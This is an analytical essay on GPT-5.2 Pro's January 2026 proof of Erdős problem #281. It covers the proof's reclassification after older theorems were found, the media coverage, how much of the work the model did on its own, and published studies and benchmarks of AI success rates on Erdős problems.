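Between 16 and 19 January 2026, people first listed #281 as an open problem that AI had solved, then as one whose answer already followed from older theorems, though the model's proof had not changed.

### From the chat to the wiki

The public link to Somani's ChatGPT conversation, which a reader copied to Hacker News, appears to begin with a hexadecimal timestamp. That would date the conversation to 23:06 UTC on 16 January, or slightly earlier if the timestamp records when Somani shared it. Okonkwo gives the date as 17 January.

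Somani posted the proof in the Erdős Problems thread before announcing it more widely. Terence Tao checked it there and wrote that he was adding it to his AI contributions wiki "as a Section 1 result", and that it was perhaps the most unambiguous one so far.

Somani then announced on X that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the problem and that no prior solutions had turned up. The post's ID number encodes the time of posting, 01:17 UTC on 18 January, which was still the evening of 17 January in the United States. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* (2026) cites the post as the source of Tao's remark, so Tao had apparently made his decision by then. If the link's timestamp is right, all of this took about 26 hours.

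Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated the news on X on 18 January. Blockchain.News had covered both posts by 4:03 that morning, in an unspecified time zone.

KoishiChan commented about Rogers' theorem soon after Brockman's post, or possibly at about the same time. Tao then wrote that he was moving the problem to Section 2, "though the new proof is still rather different from the literature proof". Hacker News readers were quoting him on 18 January, so the claim that no earlier solution was known lasted about a day after Somani's post on X.

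Tao's blog post on Rogers' theorem, which the feed archive TagTeam dates to 19 January, credited both Somani's solution "through an AI query" and KoishiChan's discovery.

### What the two sections mean

Section 1 of the wiki lists AI solutions to problems that were open as far as anyone knows. Section 2 lists AI solutions to problems thought to be open until someone found an earlier human solution. A proof in either section can be correct, so moving #281 did not mean that anyone had found an error.

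Some readers misunderstood the correction. When someone on Hacker News asked whether anyone had verified the proof, one person pointed to Tao's approval and another replied that it had "already been walked back". Someone then explained that the proof was still correct.

The 1936 paper contains only half of the argument, and Erdős and Graham did not ask the question until 1980. So others went too far in the opposite direction when they wrote that Erdős had published the solution 90 years earlier and that Somani and Tao hadn't bothered to look.

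Section 2 seems right for the status of problem #281, since the solution is a short combination of two theorems that were both in print before 1980. One can still reasonably object that the section number doesn't show that the proof was apparently new. No earlier publication seems to have contained it, whereas the answer to #1089 is in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, according to Feng and colleagues.

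The Google DeepMind study has the same problem. In the 5 February 2026 version, Feng and colleagues call #281 redundant with the literature and add in a footnote that the AI proof differs from the earlier one. But their table of novel autonomous results still lists #281 under "Autonomous Resolution", even though the caption excludes independent rediscoveries. They may have kept it there because the proof is different, or they may have forgotten to update the table. Someone who copies only the table will report the wrong status.

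The paper also suggests why #281 had looked like a clear case. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the AI results for #205, #401, #728 and #729, stresses that those arguments closely follow earlier human ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 had no obvious precedent in earlier work on the problem.

### What the news reports carried

Somani claimed that no prior solutions had been *found*. The Blockchain.News summary makes the much stronger claim that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem "without any prior human solutions". The article may have appeared before KoishiChan's discovery, but its "latest update" is still from 4:03 on 18 January, and it contains no correction.

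*Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) appeared later, at 17:00 on 19 January. This was after the move to Section 2, but the article still calls #281 an open problem and gives only Tao's first verdict. It also reports Tao as saying that the proof is significantly different from "previous theories". This looks like a garbled version of his comment, made while announcing the move, that the new proof differs from the literature proof. If so, the article reported the difference as praise but left out the correction that the literature already contained a proof.

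The Decoder came closer. It quotes the first verdict, then says that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, although Tao confirms that the model's proof is "rather different". But it doesn't say that the earlier proofs changed the problem's status, and it uses them to question whether the model had copied rather than whether the problem had been open.

Okonkwo gives the fullest account of the correction, including the older theorems and Tao's correspondence with Tenenbaum. However, Okonkwo mentions the theorems only after a headline about an independent proof of a "45-Year Number Theory Conjecture" and an opening that describes the problem as unresolved for all that time.

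Later coverage shortened the story again. heise's *Creative solution*, an article about the proof of #1196, says that GPT-5.2 solved #281 and #728 in January. It adds that "this time" the problem had not already been solved in the literature, but doesn't say which of the earlier problems already had a solution there.

Dataconomy published an article about Somani on 19 January that covers only #397, not #281. The article also described the proof as original, but #397 turned out to be a variant of a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

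| Report | Tao's first verdict on #281 | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain.News | Yes | No |
| Hüseynzadə | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | Partly: mentions earlier proofs but not the new status |
| Okonkwo | Yes | Yes, but not in the headline |
| heise | No | No clear mention |
| Dataconomy | No | No: covers only #397 |

The six articles suggest that a short quotation from a famous mathematician is easier to pass on than a correction that depends on the difference between a new proof and a new theorem, but they are too few to show how the press as a whole covered the result.

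### The ten problems of October 2025

Three months earlier, OpenAI had to retract a claim about Erdős problems. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* explains that the model had identified solutions that already existed. The literature search by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had found them.

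GPT-5 had found the papers, so the word "found" was accurate in one sense, but "previously unsolved" was false. Together, the two phrases suggested that GPT-5 had worked out the answers itself. Tao and Thomas Bloom clarified what had happened, according to heise. According to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, taunted OpenAI, and Weil promptly took the post down.

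GPT-5 had located other people's solutions to the ten problems, so without its mentions of novelty, Weil's announcement would describe a useful literature search. In January, however, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote its own proof of #281, so Somani's announcement would still describe a new proof even with every mention of novelty removed.

The #281 case also differed in what people knew at the time. The October results were earlier publications, so the existing solutions were part of the evidence for the claim. When the #281 result was announced, neither Somani nor Tao knew of an earlier solution. Somani accurately reported the outcome of a search, although the search had missed an earlier solution.

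Tao announced both his original decision about #281 and the later change in the discussion thread, so readers could see what had changed and why. Weil instead deleted his original post, which stopped people from sharing it but also removed the most obvious place for an explanation. Journalists were still retelling that episode in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a disproof of a geometry conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946. The company published companion remarks alongside the result, and TechCrunch took this as a sign that OpenAI had avoided repeating the mistake.

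### How to announce a similar result

Somani first posted the proof where specialists could check it, which was the most important step. He also shared the conversation. An announcement should also include the model's exact name, whether web search was on, and how many other attempts there were.

A public post can also turn up earlier work that a search has missed. One Hacker News reader joked that the best way to find an old proof is to post a new one, and this is roughly what happened with #281. KoishiChan pointed to Rogers' theorem within about two days of the chat. Specialists who see a new proof have a reason to look at a problem they had ignored, and they can see which facts would be enough to solve it.

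It is still worth searching before posting, and again after the proof exists, when the search can cover the proof's main claims as well as the original question.

The next step is to wait before announcing the result on social media. A few hours would have been enough for #333, and one more day for #281, but a short wait can't rule out an earlier solution. Feng and colleagues ran their model in early December 2025 and spent weeks checking the results. Investigating the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took them longer than any other step. Their count of novel autonomous solutions fell from a high of nine to four, and some results were no longer considered novel only after the paper was public.

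Waiting to announce a result risks someone else publishing it first. While the DeepMind team was checking its results, Somani independently announced the same counterexample to #397. The team could show from its logs that it had found the counterexample earlier, but chose to cede priority. Posting a proof in the problem's discussion thread before announcing it more widely avoids most of this risk, because the post dates the proof without claiming that the theorem is new.

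The announcement should say who searched for earlier solutions, where and when, because readers could easily misread "no prior solutions found" as "no prior solutions exist". If true, a statement like "Tao has checked the proof. We searched the site and the papers it cites, and had found no earlier solution as of 17 January" would be harder to exaggerate.

If an earlier solution appears, whoever announced the result should correct the claim where they made it, preferably with an edit or a reply visible from the original post. Anyone who repeated the claim should do the same, especially someone with an audience as large as Brockman's. Any headline, summary or table that gives the old status should also be corrected. For #281, two sentences would be enough: "The answer already follows from theorems published in 1936 and 1966. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof is correct and uses a different method."

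## How much of the work the model did on its own

When we call the proof GPT-5.2 Pro's, we credit the model with finding the idea and writing it down. The result also depended on nine other tasks. People did most of these, sometimes with help from other AI systems.

| Task | Who did it | How well we know this |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Erdős and Graham | Documented |
| Choosing it | Somani | Documented, but his reasons are unknown |
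| Writing the prompt | Somani, apparently by pasting the site's wording | Inferred from the matching text |
| Finding the idea | GPT-5.2 Pro | Inferred, since the prompt suggests no method |
| Writing the proof | GPT-5.2 Pro | Documented in the shared conversation |
| Summarising it for the thread | Somani, or a model he asked | Unknown which |
| Naming the weakest step | Somani, or a model he asked | Unknown which |
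| Verifying the proof | Tao, and other people using language models | Documented |
| Formalising it in Lean | Aristotle and Gemini 3.0 Flash | Documented |
| Searching the literature | Somani or others before the announcement, KoishiChan and Tao afterwards | Documented only for the later search |
| Placing the result among known ones | KoishiChan, Tao and Tenenbaum | Documented |

Choosing a problem can take judgement. Grayzel, in *What it looks like to do math with*, describes looking for one that nobody had seriously attempted and that carried no reward. Grayzel assumed that the models were already good enough and that success depended on picking well. But Barreto and Price began by picking problems at random, according to Scientific American. Somani may have done either. His choice affected the chance of success, but it didn't help the model with the argument.

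The summary and the warning, which came after the proof, are harder to attribute. Whoever singled out the step from the profinite integers back to the ordinary ones probably understood how the argument fits together. Somani had worked as a quantitative researcher and may have seen the difficulty himself. He may also have asked a model, since GPT-5.2 Pro flagged apparently the same step when another researcher ran it on the proof. If he did, AI did more of the checking than the thread suggests.

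Readers had to do unusually little work to follow the model's text, and Tao could check the answer as the model had written it. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved #1196 three months later, the mathematician Jared Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor", and an expert had to sift through it to understand the argument.

Tao's reading of the proof also matters because formalising software can do some of the mathematics. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised. The draft wrongly assumed that a function gave different outputs for different inputs, and Aristotle replaced it with a variation that worked. The researchers discovered this only after the formal proof was complete, when they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language. For #281, our best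 evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro got every step right is therefore Tao's review, not the Lean version.

### Credit for the proof and for the result

GPT-5.2 Pro deserves nearly all the credit for the proof itself. The prompt appears to contain only the question, the answer contains a complete argument, and Tao found no errors in it. Nobody is known to have suggested ergodic theory, supplied a lemma or repaired a step.

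The mathematical result owes much more to people. Erdős and Graham saw that the question was worth asking. Without Tao's review, other mathematicians would have had a plausible proof without knowing whether it was correct. KoishiChan then showed in a comment that the answer follows from older theorems. Rogers' theorem also shows that the all-zero choice of remainders is always the worst, which the model's proof does not. Kucheriaviy's later work on other number systems also builds on Rogers' theorem. The model still contributed indirectly, since its proof prompted people to look at #281 again.

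"The model solved the problem alone" is a fair description if it means that the model got from the question to a proof without human help. Even that is uncertain, because the proof may have been in the training data, the model may have found it on the web, or Somani may have discarded other attempts.

### The proof may have been in the training data

Because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.2's training data, we have only indirect evidence about this.

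The model almost certainly didn't copy the solution KoishiChan found. Its proof uses neither Rogers' theorem nor the Davenport–Erdős theorem, and a model that had seen the two combined would more likely have given the three-line argument.

The obscurity of Rogers' theorem adds less to this reply than it seems to, because a freely available version of the 2007 paper by Filaseta and colleagues states it. Wikipedia's *Rogers sieving theorem* describes it as having long been a folk theorem, meaning one that some specialists know but that is hardly documented in the published literature. Such results can appear in lecture notes or forum posts that few people cite. The theorem may well have been in GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, but this matters little because the proof doesn't use it.

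Someone could also have written an ergodic proof of #281, or of an equivalent statement under another name, that has gone unnoticed. There is some evidence against this. KoishiChan, who had often found earlier literature for problems that AI seemed to have solved, found a different argument from the model's for #281. But once a solution had turned up, people had less reason to keep looking for one that used the model's method. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek left out exactly the step that an ergodic proof would have supplied, which would be surprising if such a proof were widely available. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one run of one other model.

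The model may have drawn on a related argument about a different problem, and this possibility is the hardest to exclude. Its proof is a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, which has many applications in textbooks. GPT-5.2 Pro probably adapted what it had learned from them to covering congruences. A human ergodic theorist would have done much the same, so learning the standard tools from other people's work does not mean that the model copied the proof.

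Most of the credit for the idea would belong to an earlier paper if that paper had already used the profinite integers to get a single k that works for every choice of congruence classes in a similar covering problem, and the model had only changed the details. Nobody has pointed to such a paper, but one from an unrelated field, or an unpublished note, could still turn up.

We would probably learn more from testing GPT-5.2 Pro on variations of the problem than from another literature search. For example, someone could ask it whether the theorem still holds for pairs of integers, or when the uncovered sets only have lower density 0. The theorem holds in both cases, and the model's method proves it with small changes, but the three-line argument no longer works. A model that had memorised one text would probably do worse on these questions than one that could construct the argument.

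### The model may have searched the web

There is no record of whether the model searched the web during its 41 minutes of reasoning. Dataconomy and others reported that the same model found a related web page while working on problem #397, so it could have searched here too.

A search may not have helped much. The problem's page contained no proof, GPT-5 had already failed to find one elsewhere, and KoishiChan had not yet posted the comment. The most useful source would probably have been the paper by Filaseta and colleagues, but a model that found Rogers' theorem there would have had good reason to use it. The model might also have looked up the exact statement of Birkhoff's theorem, as a mathematician might.

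For #397, the model found a web page with a construction that answered almost the same question. No known page contained the main idea of the #281 proof. If the model did search the web for #281, it didn't work entirely from memory, but we would still have no one else to credit with the proof.

Anyone who repeats the experiment now has to turn search off because the answer is on the problem's page. GPT-5.2 Pro is still suitable for this because its training data ends in August 2025. Newer models may have learned the proof from the thread.

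### Other runs may have been discarded

Somani may have tried #281 many times before he shared one conversation. The same uncertainty affects most results of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao said that the evidence from open problems had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions".

If the proof was the 32nd answer to the same prompt, the total reasoning time would be about 22 hours instead of 41 minutes, and the model would look much less reliable. Somani would also have played a larger part, because he would have had to recognise that the other 31 answers were wrong or incomplete. That takes skill when a proof depends on the order of two limits, unless he asked another model to check the answers.

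But however many answers were discarded, nearly all of the proof's content came from the model. Picking one answer out of 32 conveys only as much information as answering five yes-or-no questions, because 2⁵ = 32, and picking one out of a thousand conveys about as much as answering ten. The proof involves far more choices than that, including which larger space to use, how to average over it, and how to turn a shift into new remainders.

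Earlier conversations would matter more if Somani had passed on ideas from them. The prompt appears to have contained only the problem's statement, and if so, he did not pass on any ideas there. But ChatGPT can also use saved instructions and past conversations, and a shared link may not show either. There is no sign that Somani gave the model a hint this way. Still, anyone who wants to show that a model worked alone should turn these features off and say so.

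### Comparison with problem #728

Less than two weeks earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had solved another Erdős problem, #728. Tao wrote on Mastodon that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt.

Erdős Problem #728 is about how large a+b−n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a+b−n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, then 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, and a+b−n is 2. For infinitely many n, a+b−n can be close to any chosen multiple of log n, even when a and b must both stay well below n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and how it came about.

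In the proof, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the difference is k. The condition is then that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In the example, m = 5 and k = 2, and 21 divides 252.

The proof checks this kind of divisibility one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides the larger number equals the number of carries when we write m in base p and add it to itself. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding it to itself produces two carries, so 252 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. Large primes cause no difficulty. For the small primes, the proof counts the exceptions to show that some m produces enough carries for all of them at once.

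Kevin Barreto, who operated the two systems, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. But the problem's wording was vague, and the others in the discussion thread agreed that he had answered only part of what Erdős probably meant. The next day, he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to cover the version they had settled on. The answer was yes, and Aristotle completed a formal proof on 6 January.

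For a while, some people thought the second attempt had used a human's mathematical observation, but Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao also vouched for the result's autonomy. People still chose the question and told Barreto that the first answer fell short. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, GPT-5.2 Pro's original proof also had minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically.

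KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution to #728 and did not find one, but the method was close to existing work. In 2015, Carl Pomerance had proved that for each fixed k and almost all n, n + k divides the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. Like the AI proof, his used Kummer's theorem and the idea that the digits of most numbers behave as if they were random. The AI proof lets k grow with n and deals with a more complicated divisor. On 11 January, Pomerance told the people in the thread that a similar result should follow from his own argument with one extra lemma, which was identical to a lemma in the AI proof. He then wrote this up.

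| | #728 | #281 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Vague until people in the thread settled its meaning | Clear from the start |
| Requests to GPT-5.2 Pro | At least two, with feedback in between | One in the shared conversation |
| Errors in the model's proof | Minor ones, which Aristotle fixed | None that Tao found |
| Earlier solution | None found by late January 2026 | Follows from two older theorems |
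| Method | Close to Pomerance's | Different from the known solution |

GPT-5.2 Pro worked more autonomously on #281 than on #728, because it apparently needed only the original question and produced a correct proof without feedback or repairs. The #281 theorem is less novel, since two published results already implied it, while nobody had found the #728 theorem in the literature. But the #281 proof is more novel, because it shares no main step with the known solution, whereas Pomerance could reach a result like #728 by extending his own paper.

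A few days before the #281 result, Tao wrote on Mastodon about a trade-off between how much AI contributes to a solution and how difficult or novel the solution is. At one end, he put short solutions that AI finds by itself, mostly with a standard technique. For many of these, someone later found a very similar result with a similar proof. At the other end, he put difficult research papers in which people do most of the mathematics and use AI for code, references or pictures.

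Problem #281 mostly fits the first description. Its proof is short and uses a standard principle from ergodic theory, although the earlier solution uses a different method. According to The Decoder, Tao thinks the trade-off is partly a selection effect. People can run autonomous systems on hundreds of obscure problems at little cost, and many of those problems have simple solutions.

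## What one success says about the success rate

A model's success rate is the number of problems it solves divided by the number people give it. Somani's result adds one solved problem, but nobody knows how many problems people have given the model. If people try hundreds of problems and announce only the solutions, the announcements don't show how often the model succeeds.

Suppose a model can solve 1% of the open problems people give it. It would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 problems, and a 95% chance in 300. The announcement of that success would look the same if the model could solve half of all open problems.

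Somani had two successes about a week apart. That would be impressive if he tried only those two problems, because at a success rate of 1.5%, the chance of solving two randomly chosen problems is about 1 in 4,400. But he may have tried many others (133 problems would give two successes on average at that rate), or he may have been good at choosing easy ones. Even a full log of his attempts would not include everyone else who gave Erdős problems to the same model that month without success.

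### Tao's warning

Tao (2026) described this bias in a Mastodon post on 17 January, a few hours before Somani announced the #281 result on X. He wrote that people and companies have little reason to report that their AI tool made no progress on a problem, and that the failures they do report are less likely to go viral. The results the public hears about are therefore heavily skewed towards successes.

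Companies have continued to announce successes without saying how many problems they tried. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture during testing on "a collection of Erdős problems". The announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures. In August, after OpenAI published ten more results, its researcher Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

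OpenAI did say how many problems it posed for its much larger release in October. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the company posed about 4,000 problems and published 719 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate either. A family can include several claims and their consequences, and OpenAI selected and combined the outputs before publishing them.

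### A public record of failures

In his post, Tao recommended Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database because it documents failures as well as successes. Most of the attempts in *Problem Hunting with LLMs* come from GPT-5.2 Pro, the model Somani used.

An attempt starts as "unreviewed", and users can flag it for attention. Reviewers mark it "incorrect" if they find a mistake, "partial" if it makes some real progress but is far from a solution, and "plausible" if it looks promising but is incomplete or unverified. "Accepted" means someone has verified the answer, with a citation. The remaining labels ("known", "trivial" and "technicality") cover answers that may be correct but add little or miss the point of the problem.

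The review labels matter because "solved" on this site means only that the model claimed to have a solution, so a count of "solved" problems would measure the model's confidence.

Based on this record, Tao estimated the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that would mean at least six to twelve solutions, which he considered impressive. But he added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach. The Decoder reported the rate in the same article as the #281 result.

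The figure is rough. Contributors decide which attempts to submit, and a correct answer that nobody has reviewed doesn't count as a success.

Tao gave the same range in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By then AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, nearly all of which had almost no earlier literature. He knew of three attempts to run leading models on every remaining problem at once. They had produced minor observations and some forgotten solutions, but no new solution by AI alone. He said that "you just pick the winners" when using the tools on this scale.

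### 700 problems in one week

The Google DeepMind study has a clearer denominator. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the Erdős Problems site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker, which evaluates answers written in ordinary mathematical prose, rejected most of its answers. Mathematicians examined the remaining 212 and graded 200 of them. The other 12 were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question itself was open-ended.

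| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| New results, as far as the researchers know | 4 | 0.6% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers addressed a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Sometimes the site or Erdős himself had left out a condition. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions.

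In five of the 13 useful answers, Aletheia found a solution that had already been published. In another four, it produced its own solution, and the researchers later found a different one in the literature. Only the last four appear to be new, and two of them solve only part of a problem. The researchers judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

*From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Some of the 700 problems were not really open, and five of the 13 successes were literature searches. Without those five, the rate is 8 out of 700, or 1.1%. That rate could also be too low, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check had rejected, and some of those may have been correct.

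Problem #281 was still listed as open that week, so Aletheia presumably tried it, but it is not among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it less than six weeks later. One run of each system can't show which was better, but it does show that a problem can count as a failure in a large study even though another model of the same period can solve it.

The study also gives a rate that is more useful to someone who already has a convincing answer. Of the 200 graded answers, all of which had passed Aletheia's check, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Somani had a convincing answer when he posted his proof for review, although it came from a different model. A reader who knew these figures would have had good reason to expect an error in Somani's proof.

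### 68 difficult problems under the same rules

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research group Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, fixes the list of problems in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before the release.

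Each of the 68 conjectures is stated in Lean, and the AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can't use the internet, but it has a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. It disproved #74, about infinite graphs, for $218, and proved #126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

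The score depends partly on the budget. During the same run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem #1, but that cost $405, which was over the limit, so it didn't count. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three out of 68, or about 4%.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using various budgets and settings. Including the benchmark run, the results were:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
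|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

So a score of 3% doesn't mean that every problem had a 3% chance of being solved. The model solved two problems every time, three some of the time, and most of the others never. Even with an average of one or two percent across all Erdős problems, GPT-5.2 Pro's chance of solving #281 could have been 5% or 95%. Estimating it would require repeated runs on #281 itself.

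The repeated attempts also help compare the models. Two successes against none is weak evidence of a difference, because a model with a 3% chance on each problem would score zero about one time in eight. But GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts while the other four models failed on both, which is much harder to explain by luck.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The success rates of 1.9% for December 2025 and 3% for August 2026 are a poor measure of how much AI improved in those eight months, because the problems were very different. Aletheia tried everything on the list, including questions at the level of student exercises, while Bloom selected problems he thought were among the most difficult and interesting.

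The success rate also depends on whether proofs must be written in prose or in Lean. Feng and colleagues accepted proofs in prose and overlooked minor inaccuracies. In Lean, a model has to prove every step, including any standard theorem that Lean's library lacks. According to Epoch AI, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. A model could therefore find a correct argument but score zero because it failed to formalise it.

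The success on #281 would count differently under each set of rules. In the Google DeepMind study, it would count as a rediscovery, which would put it among the 13 useful answers but not the four new ones. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-5.2 Pro's prose proof would have scored zero because other AI systems wrote the Lean proof. Bloom probably would not have chosen the problem anyway, because so little work on it had been published.

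Other studies show how much the choice of problems can change the result. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of these were variants or parts of a larger problem, and the agent unambiguously solved only four full problems.

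First Proof, at the other extreme, uses questions that mathematicians have recently answered in their own research but never posted online. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that its second batch tested four AI systems on ten questions, and that expert referees passed at least one answer to seven of them. That 70% combines the successes of all four systems, and the problems all had fairly short proofs. Open problems aren't guaranteed to have short proofs, and some may be far beyond any current method.

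*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test of a model on 100 problems in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations. The researchers left out the most famous problems. Before trying the problems, the model estimated its chance of solving each one at between 50% and 99%. The main analysis covers the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open at that point. With a 50% chance on each, the model would have been expected to solve about 43, but it solved nine, or 10%. A record of a model's attempts is therefore a better guide to its success rate than its own forecast.

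| Study | Problems | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Problem Hunting with LLMs* | Erdős problems of any difficulty | A verified solution | 1–2%, by Tao's estimate |
| Feng and colleagues | 700 listed as open | A correct answer to the intended question, even if already published | 1.9% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 chosen for interest and difficulty | A Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 | 3% for GPT-6 Astra, 0% for four others |
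| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | 87 in geometric analysis, none of them famous | A solution to the open problem | 10% |

### Tao's four shortcomings and #281

Tao's essay, based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, explains why most public evidence about AI and mathematics is hard to interpret. People announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human guidance, or how much the problem overlaps with earlier literature. The evidence from problem #281 has some of these shortcomings but not all.

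The solution to problem #281 is fully subject to reporting bias. Somani set out to establish a baseline, but there is no public list of the problems he tried, and this result became known because it was a success.

The successful run took 41 minutes, but we don't know how much time went into any failed attempts before it. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts cost less than $250 each. But at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, about forty times as much. The total time behind #281 could likewise be about forty times the 41 minutes, or it could be little more than 41 minutes.

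Human guidance is mostly not a concern in this case, because the conversation is public and its one prompt apparently contains no hints. AI companies have disclosed much less about how they obtained many of the more famous results of 2026. But Somani chose the problem, so the conversation doesn't show how the model would do on a problem chosen at random.

The result partly overlaps with earlier literature. Two older theorems imply it, but the proof uses neither of them and appears to be new, although nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data. The overlap is at least well documented, which Tao says is often not true of such results.

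This kind of overlap was common. *From Solvers to Research* reports that by the end of June 2026, Tao's wiki listed 57 problems under AI work with no significant human help and no comparable literature. Another 24 were in the category that fits #281, where someone later found comparable literature. The counts include partial, incorrect and unverified results, but they suggest that an early claim of novelty had a substantial chance of being wrong, even when the proof was correct.

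### The rest of 2026

The success rates from January were soon out of date. In April, GPT-5.4 Pro needed only a single prompt to solve #1196, a problem on which the specialist Jared Lichtman had got stuck, according to Scientific American. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, many of them in OpenAI's October release. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The solution to problem #281 is therefore evidence of what a publicly available model could do in January 2026, not of the limits of AI now.
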